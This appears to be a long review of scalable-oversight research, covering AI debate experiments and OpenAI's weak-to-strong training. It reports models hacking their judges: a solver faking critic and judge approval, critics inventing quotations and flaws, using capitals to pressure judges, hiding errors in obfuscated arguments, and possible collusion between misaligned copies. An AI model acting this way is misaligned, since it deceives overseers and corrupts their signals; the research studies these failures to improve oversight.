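Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later rounds, the successful judges reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. The extra text alone does not explain the benefit, since judges on the programming problems did not do as well when a second independent consultant replaced the critic. A single independent check helped, and it is much simpler than the long exchange that the theory of debate relies on.

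The successful judges also scored within three points of the critic, so a developer who used the critic's opinion as the label would have done about as well. A judge is worthwhile only if the critic might be dishonest. This experiment did not test that, because the critic was free to give its actual opinion.

These conditions fit DeepMind's closed-task results reasonably well, since Gemini Pro 1.5 had no better debater to learn from and Gemma 7B was probably too weak to check what it was told. But this explanation was made after the fact, and Elasky and colleagues warn that their test does not apply directly to debates where researchers assign the sides. They also say that five pairs are too few to separate the effect of the critic's advantage from that of general capability. The three successful pairs were the most capable, and in the two unsuccessful pairs the critic had no advantage and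 the judge also stopped checking.

### Are people better judges than language models?

If the problem is specific to AI judges, debate could still serve its original purpose of helping people. Khan and colleagues report that their AI judges were overconfident and favored longer arguments, even when these were worse. The judges also sometimes changed their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, and sometimes accepted quotations that the checking program had marked as unverified.

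AI judges gained as much from debate as human judges did in the same study. Human accuracy rose from 60% without help to 88% with debate, and AI accuracy rose from 48% to 76%, a gain of 28 points for each. The faults of AI judges did not stop debate from working when it supplied missing information.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model judges without hiding a text from them. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. They arranged for about half the human judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely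 to accept a false statement about American policy towards them.

Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help them. The model judges already knew most of the answers, so in a second set of tests the researchers instructed them to hold either a correct or a mistaken belief about the topic. This lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%.

| Judge | Before and after debate, own beliefs (%) | Before and after debate, instructed beliefs (%) |
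|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 → 57.6* | Not applicable |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 → 90.4* | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.9 | 53.8 → 60.9* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 79.0 | 52.3 → 50.8 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. With their own beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about six points, but this could be chance (p = .068). The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop too large to dismiss.

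The contrast in the paper's title is stronger than these numbers support. A judge that starts at 93% has little room to improve, while one that starts at 41% would improve on average by guessing. The human percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, each with a margin of error of about ten points either way. The improvement is statistically significant, but the final score is not clearly better than guessing. And when the models started near 50%, two of the five gained seven to ten points. That comparison is also flawed, because a model told both to hold a belief and to revise it for good reasons may just be balancing the two instructions.

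Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief. This would explain why well-informed models gained little, even if they are no worse at judging than people.

People have their own weaknesses as judges. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, and told them that an AI model was usually but not always right. Each person answered four questions, and the model's initial answer was right on three of them. After talking to the model, people were right 71% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its initial answer.

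Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers, a little like a one-round debate. This did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, but in an exploratory analysis they did better than the other participants on questions where the model was wrong, much as DeepMind's judges did in open debate. In a second study, 106 people spent about 20 minutes per question researching the answers online. Half of them also had AI-generated advice on what to check, but it did not help. The research made both groups more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

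Those participants knew which answer the model preferred, whereas judges in an ordinary debate do not. But removing that clue does not guarantee that the truth will be more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that language models were equally persuasive when arguing for true and false claims if people had little confidence in their initial view. False claims were less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. The models had no opponent to object, so the result is more a reason to add a second debater than evidence that debate fails.

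### Arguing to win

Debaters try to persuade the judge, and a weak judge may be unable to tell persuasion from good reasoning. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a cooperative alternative. It used 620 very hard multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them right. In the debate version, each model defended its original answer for up to five turns. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the exact point on which they disagreed, and either could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model then gave the final answer.

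| Method | Average accuracy of the final answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6 |
| Debate | 49.2 |
| Two separate consultants, no exchange | 57.0 |
| Cooperative disagreement resolution | 62.1 |
| Better of the two strong models, alone | 64.6 |

Much of the debate score's large improvement over the judge alone could come from narrowing the choice to two answers, since a judge who then tossed a coin would get 50%. Results ranged from 33% to 69% across question sets and judges, but on average the debates did not help judges choose between the two answers.

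The comparison with separate consultants is stronger evidence against debate than the headline result. In the consultant setup, both models also argued for their own answers over five turns, but neither saw what the other wrote. The judge did almost eight points better in this setup than with debate, which suggests that rebuttals can confuse very weak judges more than they help them.

However, the cooperative method has a serious weakness as a form of oversight. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers. The score therefore mostly measures how often two strong models can find the right answer together. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and reason reliably, but debate is meant for overseeing models that can't be trusted to do so. If both models gave the same wrong answer, whether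 by mistake or to mislead the judge, the judge would almost certainly accept it.

Cooperation's advantage also reversed with better judges. For one of the two pairs of strong models, the researchers ranked the judges by how well they did alone. Cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest group of judges, but debate won by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups. These differences are small, but they suggest that an adversarial exchange can help when the judge is good enough to follow it.

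### Arguments that nobody can refute

Another problem with the format could affect even good judges. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described "obfuscated arguments," which came up when people debated simple but counterintuitive physics questions. Michael and colleagues explain that a dishonest debater could make a long argument with many parts that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could say with confidence where the mistake was.

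Suppose a debater uses 200 linked calculations to argue that a bridge design is safe, and one of them contains a subtle error. The opponent has seen a model of the bridge collapse in a test and knows that the conclusion is false, but doesn't know which calculation is wrong. If the opponent has time to check only ten, chosen at random, the chance of finding the error is 5%. The other 95% of the time, the judge sees ten correct calculations and no refutation.

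An honest and a dishonest argument that a bridge is safe might both contain 200 calculations, and an opponent who checked only ten could find nothing wrong with either. The judge therefore can't treat the lack of a refutation as a sign of truth. But if the judge rejects every long argument that nobody has fully checked, honest debaters can't win on difficult questions.

Real debaters may know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake, even if they are much more capable than the judge. The prime-number example in the theory of debate avoids this problem because Bob can always tell which half of the range has the false total.

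There is little sign that obfuscation caused the disappointing results so far. Michael and colleagues did not find it a significant problem in their debates about stories, where the dispute usually came down to a few passages. In DeepMind's failed logic debates, the losing debater had often found the flaw. Obfuscation is more of a concern for harder questions, where the full argument is too long for anyone to check.

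### What remains tangled

Hidden information is the best established of these explanations, because the quotation test changed only what the debaters could write and kept the debaters, judge and questions the same. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the critic in the programming and logic experiments also helped judges who could see everything.

The effect of the judge's strength is much harder to isolate. A stronger judge can follow the debate better, but the debaters have less of an advantage over it. Debate might therefore work best when the judge is neither too weak nor too strong. DeepMind's closed-task results loosely fit this pattern. Carro and colleagues see a similar pattern among their model judges but call their interpretation tentative because they did not directly vary the gap in ability between judge and debaters. Their human judges, who presumably faced the largest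 gap, don't fit the pattern.

It is also unclear how much making a model defend a false answer hurts debate. Debate barely helped on closed tasks when DeepMind assigned the sides, but it helped three pairs a lot when Elasky and colleagues let the critic choose. However, Elasky and colleagues also used newer models, different tasks and a judge that had to label one solution instead of choosing between two. Letting debaters choose their answers is not enough on its own, since debaters in the disagreement experiment did so and their judges still did no better than chance.

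Finally, the debaters may not have been very skilled. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the most common cause was a weak argument for the correct answer, usually with poorly chosen quotations. In the 2023 debates between people, the honest debater had not used the evidence well in 46% of the mistaken verdicts. Some apparent failures of the judge or the format may therefore be due to the debaters' lack of skill, and prompting alone cannot rule this out.

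## Does debate work better when models are trained with it?

Debate looks more useful for training models than it did for advising a judge, but the improvement so far is small. In August 2026 DeepMind reported that a model trained against a critic solved more mathematics problems than one trained by the same AI judge without a critic, and kept its accuracy for longer. This worked only when the critic had to be brief; with no limit on length, the critic learned to manipulate the judge and training failed.

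Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study at DeepMind could not test whether training improves debate, because its debaters never learned from the judge's verdicts. Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a source of training reward. They hoped that repeated play would lead to a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy, and that both debaters would then tell the truth as convincingly as they could. But training has to reach that equilibrium and stay near it, and they warned that agents might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to a dishonest opponent. Prompted models may be far from an equilibrium, so Kenton and colleagues treated their results only as a proxy for debate with training.

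Training also changes the measure of success from how often the judge is right to how often the trained model's own answers are right. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody needs to run the debate once training is over, since the agents can just give their opening answers.

### Earlier attempts to train debaters

Two earlier experiments trained debaters but still measured the judge's accuracy. Both used the QuALITY stories, hid the text from the judge, and told the debaters which answers to defend.

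In *Anthropic fall 2023 debate progress update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan described an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude 2 to write opening arguments and trained a judge alongside it, using the correct answers. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. These figures average over debaters of different strengths, so they mainly show the benefit of training the judge. Stronger debaters had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy.

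*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports more success with a fixed judge. The debater, a small open model called Llama 3 8B, wrote two speeches for the same side at each turn. Training made it more likely to produce the better one, as determined by the judge's confidence at the end of the debate. The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. The trained debaters also quoted 96% more words from the story. Consultants trained without an opponent became more repetitive, and the judge's accuracy in assessing them did not improve.

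The judge in that experiment was a version of GPT-4-Turbo, a far more capable model than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it couldn't see the story. Rebuttals also seem to have contributed little, since the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading arguments from two consultants who had never seen each other's. Competition may have taught the debaters to find better quotations without teaching them to refute an opponent.

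### One training step in DeepMind's experiment

In the 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues trained a single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to act as both solver and critic on mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. There was no hidden text, and nobody told the model to defend a wrong answer in the main experiment. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that did not change during training. Flash Lite could solve 66.7% of the validation problems, which the researchers kept out of training. The larger model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

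A single attempt at a problem goes like this:

1. The solver reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, *r*, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

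For each problem, the training program randomly chooses whether to train the solver or the critic. To train the solver, it samples several solutions to the same problem and has the critic respond to each. If one solution earns 0.75 and another 0.25, the update makes solutions like the first more likely. To train the critic, the program keeps one solution fixed and samples several critiques of it. A critique that turns six votes against the solution earns 0.75, while one that turns two earns 0.25. The solver and critic share weights, so both kinds of update change the same model.

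Training also penalizes bad formatting and critiques that exceed a word limit. None of these rewards uses the correct answers.

The researchers compared debate with two other ways of training the solver. In the baseline, the judge assessed each solution without a critic. For the ceiling, they replaced the judge with a program that checked the solver's answer against the correct one.

### What happened without a critic

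Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. The judge was getting worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

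Suppose 70 of a solver's 100 answers are right. Early in training, the judge accepts 60 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. Later it accepts 68 right answers and 24 wrong ones. The average reward has risen from 0.66 to 0.92, but the solver is no more accurate and the judge's MCC has fallen from 0.64 to 0.29. These numbers are invented, but in the baseline, reward also rose while MCC fell.

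The solver had learned to write as if it were the judge or an approving critic. It did this in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by the 60% mark. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One problem concerned a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. The boss adds nine letters to the pile in order during the day, and the eighth has been typed by lunchtime. In how many orders could the remaining letters be typed after lunch? The solver assumed that letter 9 would always be typed next and answered 128. It then made up approval from both the critic and the judge, including the remark "Bob can't find flaws", although this version of the training had no critic. The judge accepted the answer.

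The correct answer is 704. If *k* of the first seven letters are left, letter 9 can come at any of *k* + 1 places in the order, or the secretary may have typed it before lunch. That gives *k* + 2 possibilities for each set of remaining letters, not one.

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the solver held its peak accuracy. In one debate printed in the paper, the solver's answer depended on three positive numbers that cannot exist together. The critic pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge rejected the answer. In another, the critic invented a contradiction in a correct solution, but the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

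Avoiding a decline in accuracy is more important than reaching a slightly higher peak, as Kenton and colleagues also argue. On tasks with no answer key, a developer could see the reward rising but would not know when accuracy had started to fall, and so would not know when to stop training.

Reward hacking also transferred easily to new problems. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the data, the model still learned to persuade the judge on problems it had not seen, while the model trained on correct answers generalized much less well. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are largely the same across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

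### What "45% of the gap" means

The solver's peak accuracy on the validation problems was 74.74% with debate, compared with 72.63% without a critic and 77.30% when it trained on the correct answers. The PGR is therefore:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

This starts from the no-critic baseline, which had already learned a lot from the weak judge. The last column below starts instead from the 66.7% Flash Lite scored when solving the problems itself, which is the closest equivalent to the weak supervisor's score in OpenAI's PGR.

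| Solver | Peak accuracy (%) | Gap recovered from no-critic baseline | Gap recovered from judge's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Lite, the judge, solving alone | 66.7 | Not applicable | 0 |
| Trained without a critic | 72.6 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Trained with debate | 74.7 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Trained on correct answers | 77.3 | 1 | 1 |

The same two-point improvement can therefore appear as a score of 0.45 or as an increase from 0.56 to 0.76. Even the last column is not really comparable with OpenAI's results, because OpenAI's strong students learned from fixed labels, while DeepMind's judge responded to new solutions throughout training.

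The 45% is also imprecise because the ceiling comes from a single training run, while the baseline has three and debate has four. The figure would be 57% if the true ceiling were one point lower and 37% if it were one point higher. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

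### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary experiments with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues say in a blog post about the study that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these runs. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. They conclude that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

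Even with the limit, the critic often argued badly. It pointed out real gaps in the solver's reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems, wrote in bold and capital letters, and insisted that solutions had catastrophic flaws. In most runs the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. It conceded often at first but rarely by the end. The researchers saw the same behaviour when they told it to argue against every solution.

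This happens because an honest critic earns a reward only when the solution is wrong. A critic that confirms a correct solution may earn nothing, while one that raises a false objection and wins one vote in eight earns 0.125.

The DeepMind team accepts that the critic may lie, as long as the solver becomes more accurate, because it discards the critic after training and keeps only the solver's first answer. In the blog post, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty.

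That defence works only while the judge still favours correct solutions over wrong ones. If the critic wins every vote on every problem, all solutions earn zero and the solver has nothing to learn from. The word limit prevents this but may also rule out useful criticism. A critic can often explain a slip in a competition problem in 150 words, but may need more for a subtle error in a long research argument.

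A separate experiment suggests that the critic could assess solutions better than it could help the judge assess them. The researchers used the correct answers to train critics on solutions from a model that did not change. The critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, but the one rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

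The judge's task is also hard because it has to decide whether the final answer is correct, and a solution with flawed reasoning can still reach the right answer. When the critic finds an error, the judge may have to solve the problem itself to be sure. Debate is appealing in theory in large part because the judge shouldn't have to do that.

### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

To test whether debate would help a less capable judge, the researchers stopped the judge, Flash Lite, from reasoning before it answered and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The solver hacked this weaker judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more, bringing the solver's accuracy close to what it had reached with the normal judge. An extra round had brought no advantage with the normal judge, so later rounds may be most useful when the judge can't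 do the work alone.

The arguments themselves did not improve. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the solver responded with capital letters and accusations of its own. The judge still did better, which is encouraging, but the models did not have the careful exchange that the theory describes.

In another test, the researchers told the solver to give a convincing but wrong answer. It obeyed at first, sometimes even writing that it was supposed to be wrong. During training it learned to ignore the instruction, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as a normally prompted solver. This happened both with and without a critic, so the improvement came mostly from reinforcement learning. Debate again helped by slowing the hacking that followed.

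Kenton and colleagues reasonably call this a mild test. A model that follows a misleading prompt can drop the behaviour as soon as it stops being rewarded, but a model with the goal of deceiving its developers might not. Debate also depends on both sides trying to win, and two misaligned copies of a model could instead cooperate to fool the judge. The DeepMind team plans to start debate training before models are misaligned enough to do that.

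### Does the critic have to learn too?

Other researchers have also found that debate can improve the solver while the critic learns to mislead the judge. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B models on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. As in DeepMind's experiment, solvers trained with debate were more accurate than those trained without a critic but less accurate than those trained on correct answers.

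In the version with two critiques, however, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to harshly condemn every solution. Sometimes it called a solution correct in its first critique and then attacked it in its second, when the solver could no longer reply.

The solver kept improving even though the judge rejected most correct solutions. Such a judge can still provide a useful training signal if it rejects wrong solutions even more often. For example, if correct solutions win 20% of the time and wrong ones 5%, the solver still gets more reward on average for correct solutions.

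This result is preliminary. It comes from one random seed, and Wells and colleagues put more effort into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts. With a stronger judge, which could classify solutions almost perfectly from the start, the training methods gave similar results. Kenton and colleagues argue that the problems were too easy for the models. Still, two teams using different models saw critics exploit the judge, so this behavior is unlikely to be specific to Gemini.

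The research group Arcadia Alignment asked whether the critic needs training at all. For *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), it approximated training by generating many responses and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. For each of 28 questions in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. If *J*(*a*, *c*) is the judge's confidence in solution *a* after reading critique *c*, the ideal solver chooses the solution that best survives its strongest critique:

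max over *a* of [min over *c* of *J*(*a*, *c*)]

The researchers approached this ideal gradually. If a solver draws *n* solutions at random from a pool of *N*, with replacement, and keeps the one the judge likes best, the chance that it keeps the solution ranked *k*-th from the bottom is:

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With ten draws from 50 solutions, the top-ranked solution has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single random draw. The same method can select the critiques most damaging to the solver, so the researchers could strengthen either side separately.

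On the programming questions, selecting solutions that the judge rated highly lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary prompted critic reversed this effect. Selecting stronger critiques had no measurable further benefit in any of the three areas. A round of rebuttals helped with programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs.

Arcadia's result seems to conflict with DeepMind's experience. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that training with a frozen critic did no better than training with no critic, and they concluded that the critic must learn alongside the solver. A difference in method could explain the disagreement. DeepMind's training lets the solver learn a trick on one question and use it on the next, which would make a critic that never changes easy to fool. Arcadia's procedure selects among responses to one question at a time, so the solver can't carry tricks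 over.

Neither result is conclusive. DeepMind gives few details of its frozen-critic runs. Arcadia's estimates were too noisy to detect a small benefit, and an ordinary critic may already have been good enough for most of its questions. The question matters because training both players causes much of the difficulty. DeepMind had to cut its learning rate to a quarter to keep them stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver.

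### A protocol for arguments too long to check

None of these experiments dealt with obfuscated arguments, where a debater hides an error among so many steps that the opponent can't find it. Prover-estimator debate is a newer protocol designed for this problem. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks the claim whose probability it disputes most, breaks that claim down further, and continues until a claim is simple enough to check. The estimator has to give sensible probabilities but doesn't have to find the hidden error.

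Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried without success to train models with this protocol on the QuALITY stories. They began with a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear improvement, and the prover earned mostly negative rewards. In a sample transcript from a 3B model, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, although it could read the story.

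Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models learn through gradient-based training, rather than to scale alone, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The prover's behaviour hardly changed, but it was updated only once every five iterations for at most 100 iterations, so it received no more than 20 updates. Larger models of 3B and 8B parameters did no better, but the 8B run completed only 120 iterations in four days.

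They also say their results do not refute the protocol, and list small models, shallow debates and unreliable checking of the final claims among the limitations. The experiment included no arguments with deliberately hidden errors, so it did not test whether the protocol can handle them.

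## How much of the gap did OpenAI's weak-to-strong training recover?

The share of the performance gap recovered depended heavily on the task. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 labelled the training data for GPT-4, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. On chess puzzles, large models recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors. In predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, the stronger models usually recovered only about 10%.

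In this 2023 experiment, Burns and colleagues also found a fix that raised the share of the gap recovered on language tasks to nearly 80%, but it didn't help on the preference data.

### The procedure

The researchers used a series of models with the same general design and pretraining data as GPT-4. These were base models, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained as chatbots. Pretraining the largest, GPT-4 itself, took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" model in the paper is a member of this series that roughly matches GPT-2. The series did not include the released GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 models.

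For a typical language task, the experiment went like this:

1. The researchers split a set of questions with known answers into two halves, keeping related questions together.
2. They fine-tuned a small model on the first half, using the correct answers. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a particular task. This small model became the weak supervisor.
3. The weak supervisor labelled the second half. Each label was a probability, such as a 70% chance that the answer is "yes".
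4. They fine-tuned a large model on these labels to produce the strong student.
5. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers to find the strong ceiling.
6. They tested all three models on separate questions and calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR), the student's share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling.

The split matters because a supervisor that labelled its own training questions would already have seen the answers and would make unrealistically few mistakes.

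Step 4 trains the student to match the supervisor's labels, whether they are right or wrong. Any improvement over the supervisor therefore comes from questions where the student's answer differs from the supervisor's label. The paper calls this plain version "naive" fine-tuning.

While developing their methods, Burns and colleagues repeatedly checked results against the correct answers, which could have led them to choose methods that happened to suit the test questions. To limit this risk, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development.

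### Three kinds of task

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. The researchers turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions. For example, the model might see a science question with a proposed answer and have to decide whether the answer is correct. The researchers balanced the datasets so that guessing would score 50%.

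The chess puzzles came from lichess.org. The model read the moves played so far and had to write the best next move. Each puzzle had one correct answer, and the supervisor's label was a single move, with no probability attached. The researchers used 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisor, had it label another 50,000, and used 5,000 for the test.

The third task used OpenAI's private data for training ChatGPT's reward models. Each example contained a conversation, two possible replies, and a record of which reply a human labeller preferred. The model gave each reply a score, *s*₁ or *s*₂, and the difference determined its prediction:

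P(second reply preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*₂ − *s*₁))

If the two replies score equally, the probability is 50%, and if the second reply scores one point higher, it is 73%. The ground truth is which reply people chose, so even the ceiling model learned only to predict human preferences.

### Results with ordinary fine-tuning

| Task | PGR | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks (median) | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
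| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
| ChatGPT preference data | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little improvement |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every combination of models. This was encouraging because the students were trained only to reproduce the supervisors' labels.

In a February 2024 talk, Burns and colleagues gave rough accuracies for the language tasks of about 62% for a GPT-2-level model trained on correct answers and 90% for GPT-4. With these figures, a PGR of 50% would put the student at 76%. GPT-4's median PGR with the smallest supervisor was only about 25%, which would put it at 69% over the same gap.

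The language tasks may have been unusually easy for the largest models. On many of them, GPT-4 did about as well with five correctly answered examples in its prompt as it did after fine-tuning on correct answers. When the examples had weak labels instead, the largest models still matched or beat ordinary weak-to-strong fine-tuning. A few flawed labels are enough if the model mainly needs to identify which familiar task to do. A high PGR on such tasks is weaker evidence of whether weak supervision would work on a task that is harder to convey.

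On chess, the largest students did worst relative to their ceilings, which is discouraging for a method meant for systems far more capable than their supervisors. Some students of very weak supervisors scored below the same model with no puzzle training. The models were pretrained on many chess games, and training on the weak labels seems to have made their play worse.

PGR can hide the harm when weak labels make the large model worse, because it measures improvement from the supervisor's score rather than from the large model's original score. Suppose the supervisor solves 10% of puzzles, the large model solves 35% before any fine-tuning, and its ceiling is 80%. If fine-tuning on weak labels lowers the large model's score to 25%, its PGR is (25 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 0.21. That looks like modest progress, even though fine-tuning lowered the model's score by 10 percentage points.

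In a separate chess test, the researchers fine-tuned models on correct solutions to puzzles that people find easy. The models improved overall, but on hard puzzles they did about as well as they had without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. So even a supervisor who labels easy cases correctly may fail to bring out a model's ability on hard ones.

### Why the preference data matters most

The reward-modelling result is the most important of the three because RLHF, the standard way of training assistants, uses this kind of reward model, while the other tasks have no such direct role. If people's choices were as unreliable as the small model's labels, and the reward model recovered only a tenth of the gap, the chatbot would be trained with a reward model only slightly better than the people who supervised it.

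The gain in accuracy was also very small. The paper's chart of reward-model accuracy spans only about 60% to 72%. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is ten percentage points, a PGR of 10% is a gain of one point. A single gain that small could easily be noise, but the researchers found low PGRs across many pairs of models, including pairs close in size.

Burns and colleagues measured only how often the reward model picked the reply that people preferred. They did not use the reward models to train a chatbot, which they list as future work. This could make the results look better than they would be in practice, because a chatbot in training might learn to exploit the reward model's errors, as DeepMind's solver did with its AI judge. Reward models trained on weak labels might also fail when the preferences they have to predict change, which *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines.

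Nobody has a firm explanation for the poor result. Burns and colleagues suggest, in the version published at a 2024 machine learning conference, that base models may not naturally represent the comparison between two chatbot replies. Training on a great deal of text about science should help a base model learn to distinguish true statements from false ones, but it gives less help in learning which of two replies a ChatGPT labeller would choose. In the talk, they said that they had some ideas but did not really understand the difference.

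### Reinforcing the student's own predictions

The researchers tried several ways to improve on ordinary fine-tuning, and none worked on all three kinds of task.

| Remedy | Language tasks | Chess | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | Large gain when the models are far apart | Not reported | No help |
| Bootstrapping | Small gain | Large gain | No help |
| Generative fine-tuning | Not reported | Not reported | 10 to 20 points of PGR |

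The most successful remedy for language tasks was a confidence loss. A loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce. In ordinary fine-tuning it is the cross-entropy (CE) between the student's prediction and the supervisor's label, which grows as the prediction moves away from the label. The confidence loss adds a second term:

L = (1 − α) · CE(*f*(x), *f*_w(x)) + α · CE(*f*(x), *f̂*_t(x))

For a question x, *f*(x) is the student's probability of "yes" and *f*_w(x) is the supervisor's. The term *f̂*_t(x) is the student's own prediction converted to a definite answer: 1 if *f*(x) is above a threshold *t*, and 0 otherwise. The weight α determines how much this answer counts. Training with this loss is equivalent to using a blended label:

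(1 − α) · *f*_w(x) + α · *f̂*_t(x)

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student towards 0.3, and so towards "no". With the blended label, the student's 0.8 counts as 1 because it is above the threshold. If α is 0.75, the label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and the student keeps its answer.

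α starts at 0, so the student at first learns only from the supervisor's labels. Over the first fifth of training, α rises to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. This gives the student some time to learn what the task is before its own predictions start to count.

The threshold also changes during training so that exactly half of the examples in each batch count as "yes". This works because the researchers had balanced the datasets. On an unbalanced task, a developer would have to estimate the right share from the weak supervisor's predictions. Adjusting the threshold this way is also practical only when a task has a few possible answers, so it would not suit essay writing.

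With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, GPT-4 came close to its ceiling even though its supervisor was barely better than guessing. With smaller students, however, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. It reinforces whatever the student already predicts, which helps only if the student is usually right when the two models disagree. A student hardly better than its supervisor will often reinforce its own mistakes.

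The method also made results worse on two or three of the 22 datasets. These tended to be datasets where larger models did not reliably do better even when trained on correct answers.

A PGR of 80% still leaves a considerable loss of ability. If the supervisor scored 62% and the ceiling was 90%, the student would score about 84%. It would get about 16% of the questions wrong instead of 10%, an increase of more than half. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Burns and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 trained this way performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

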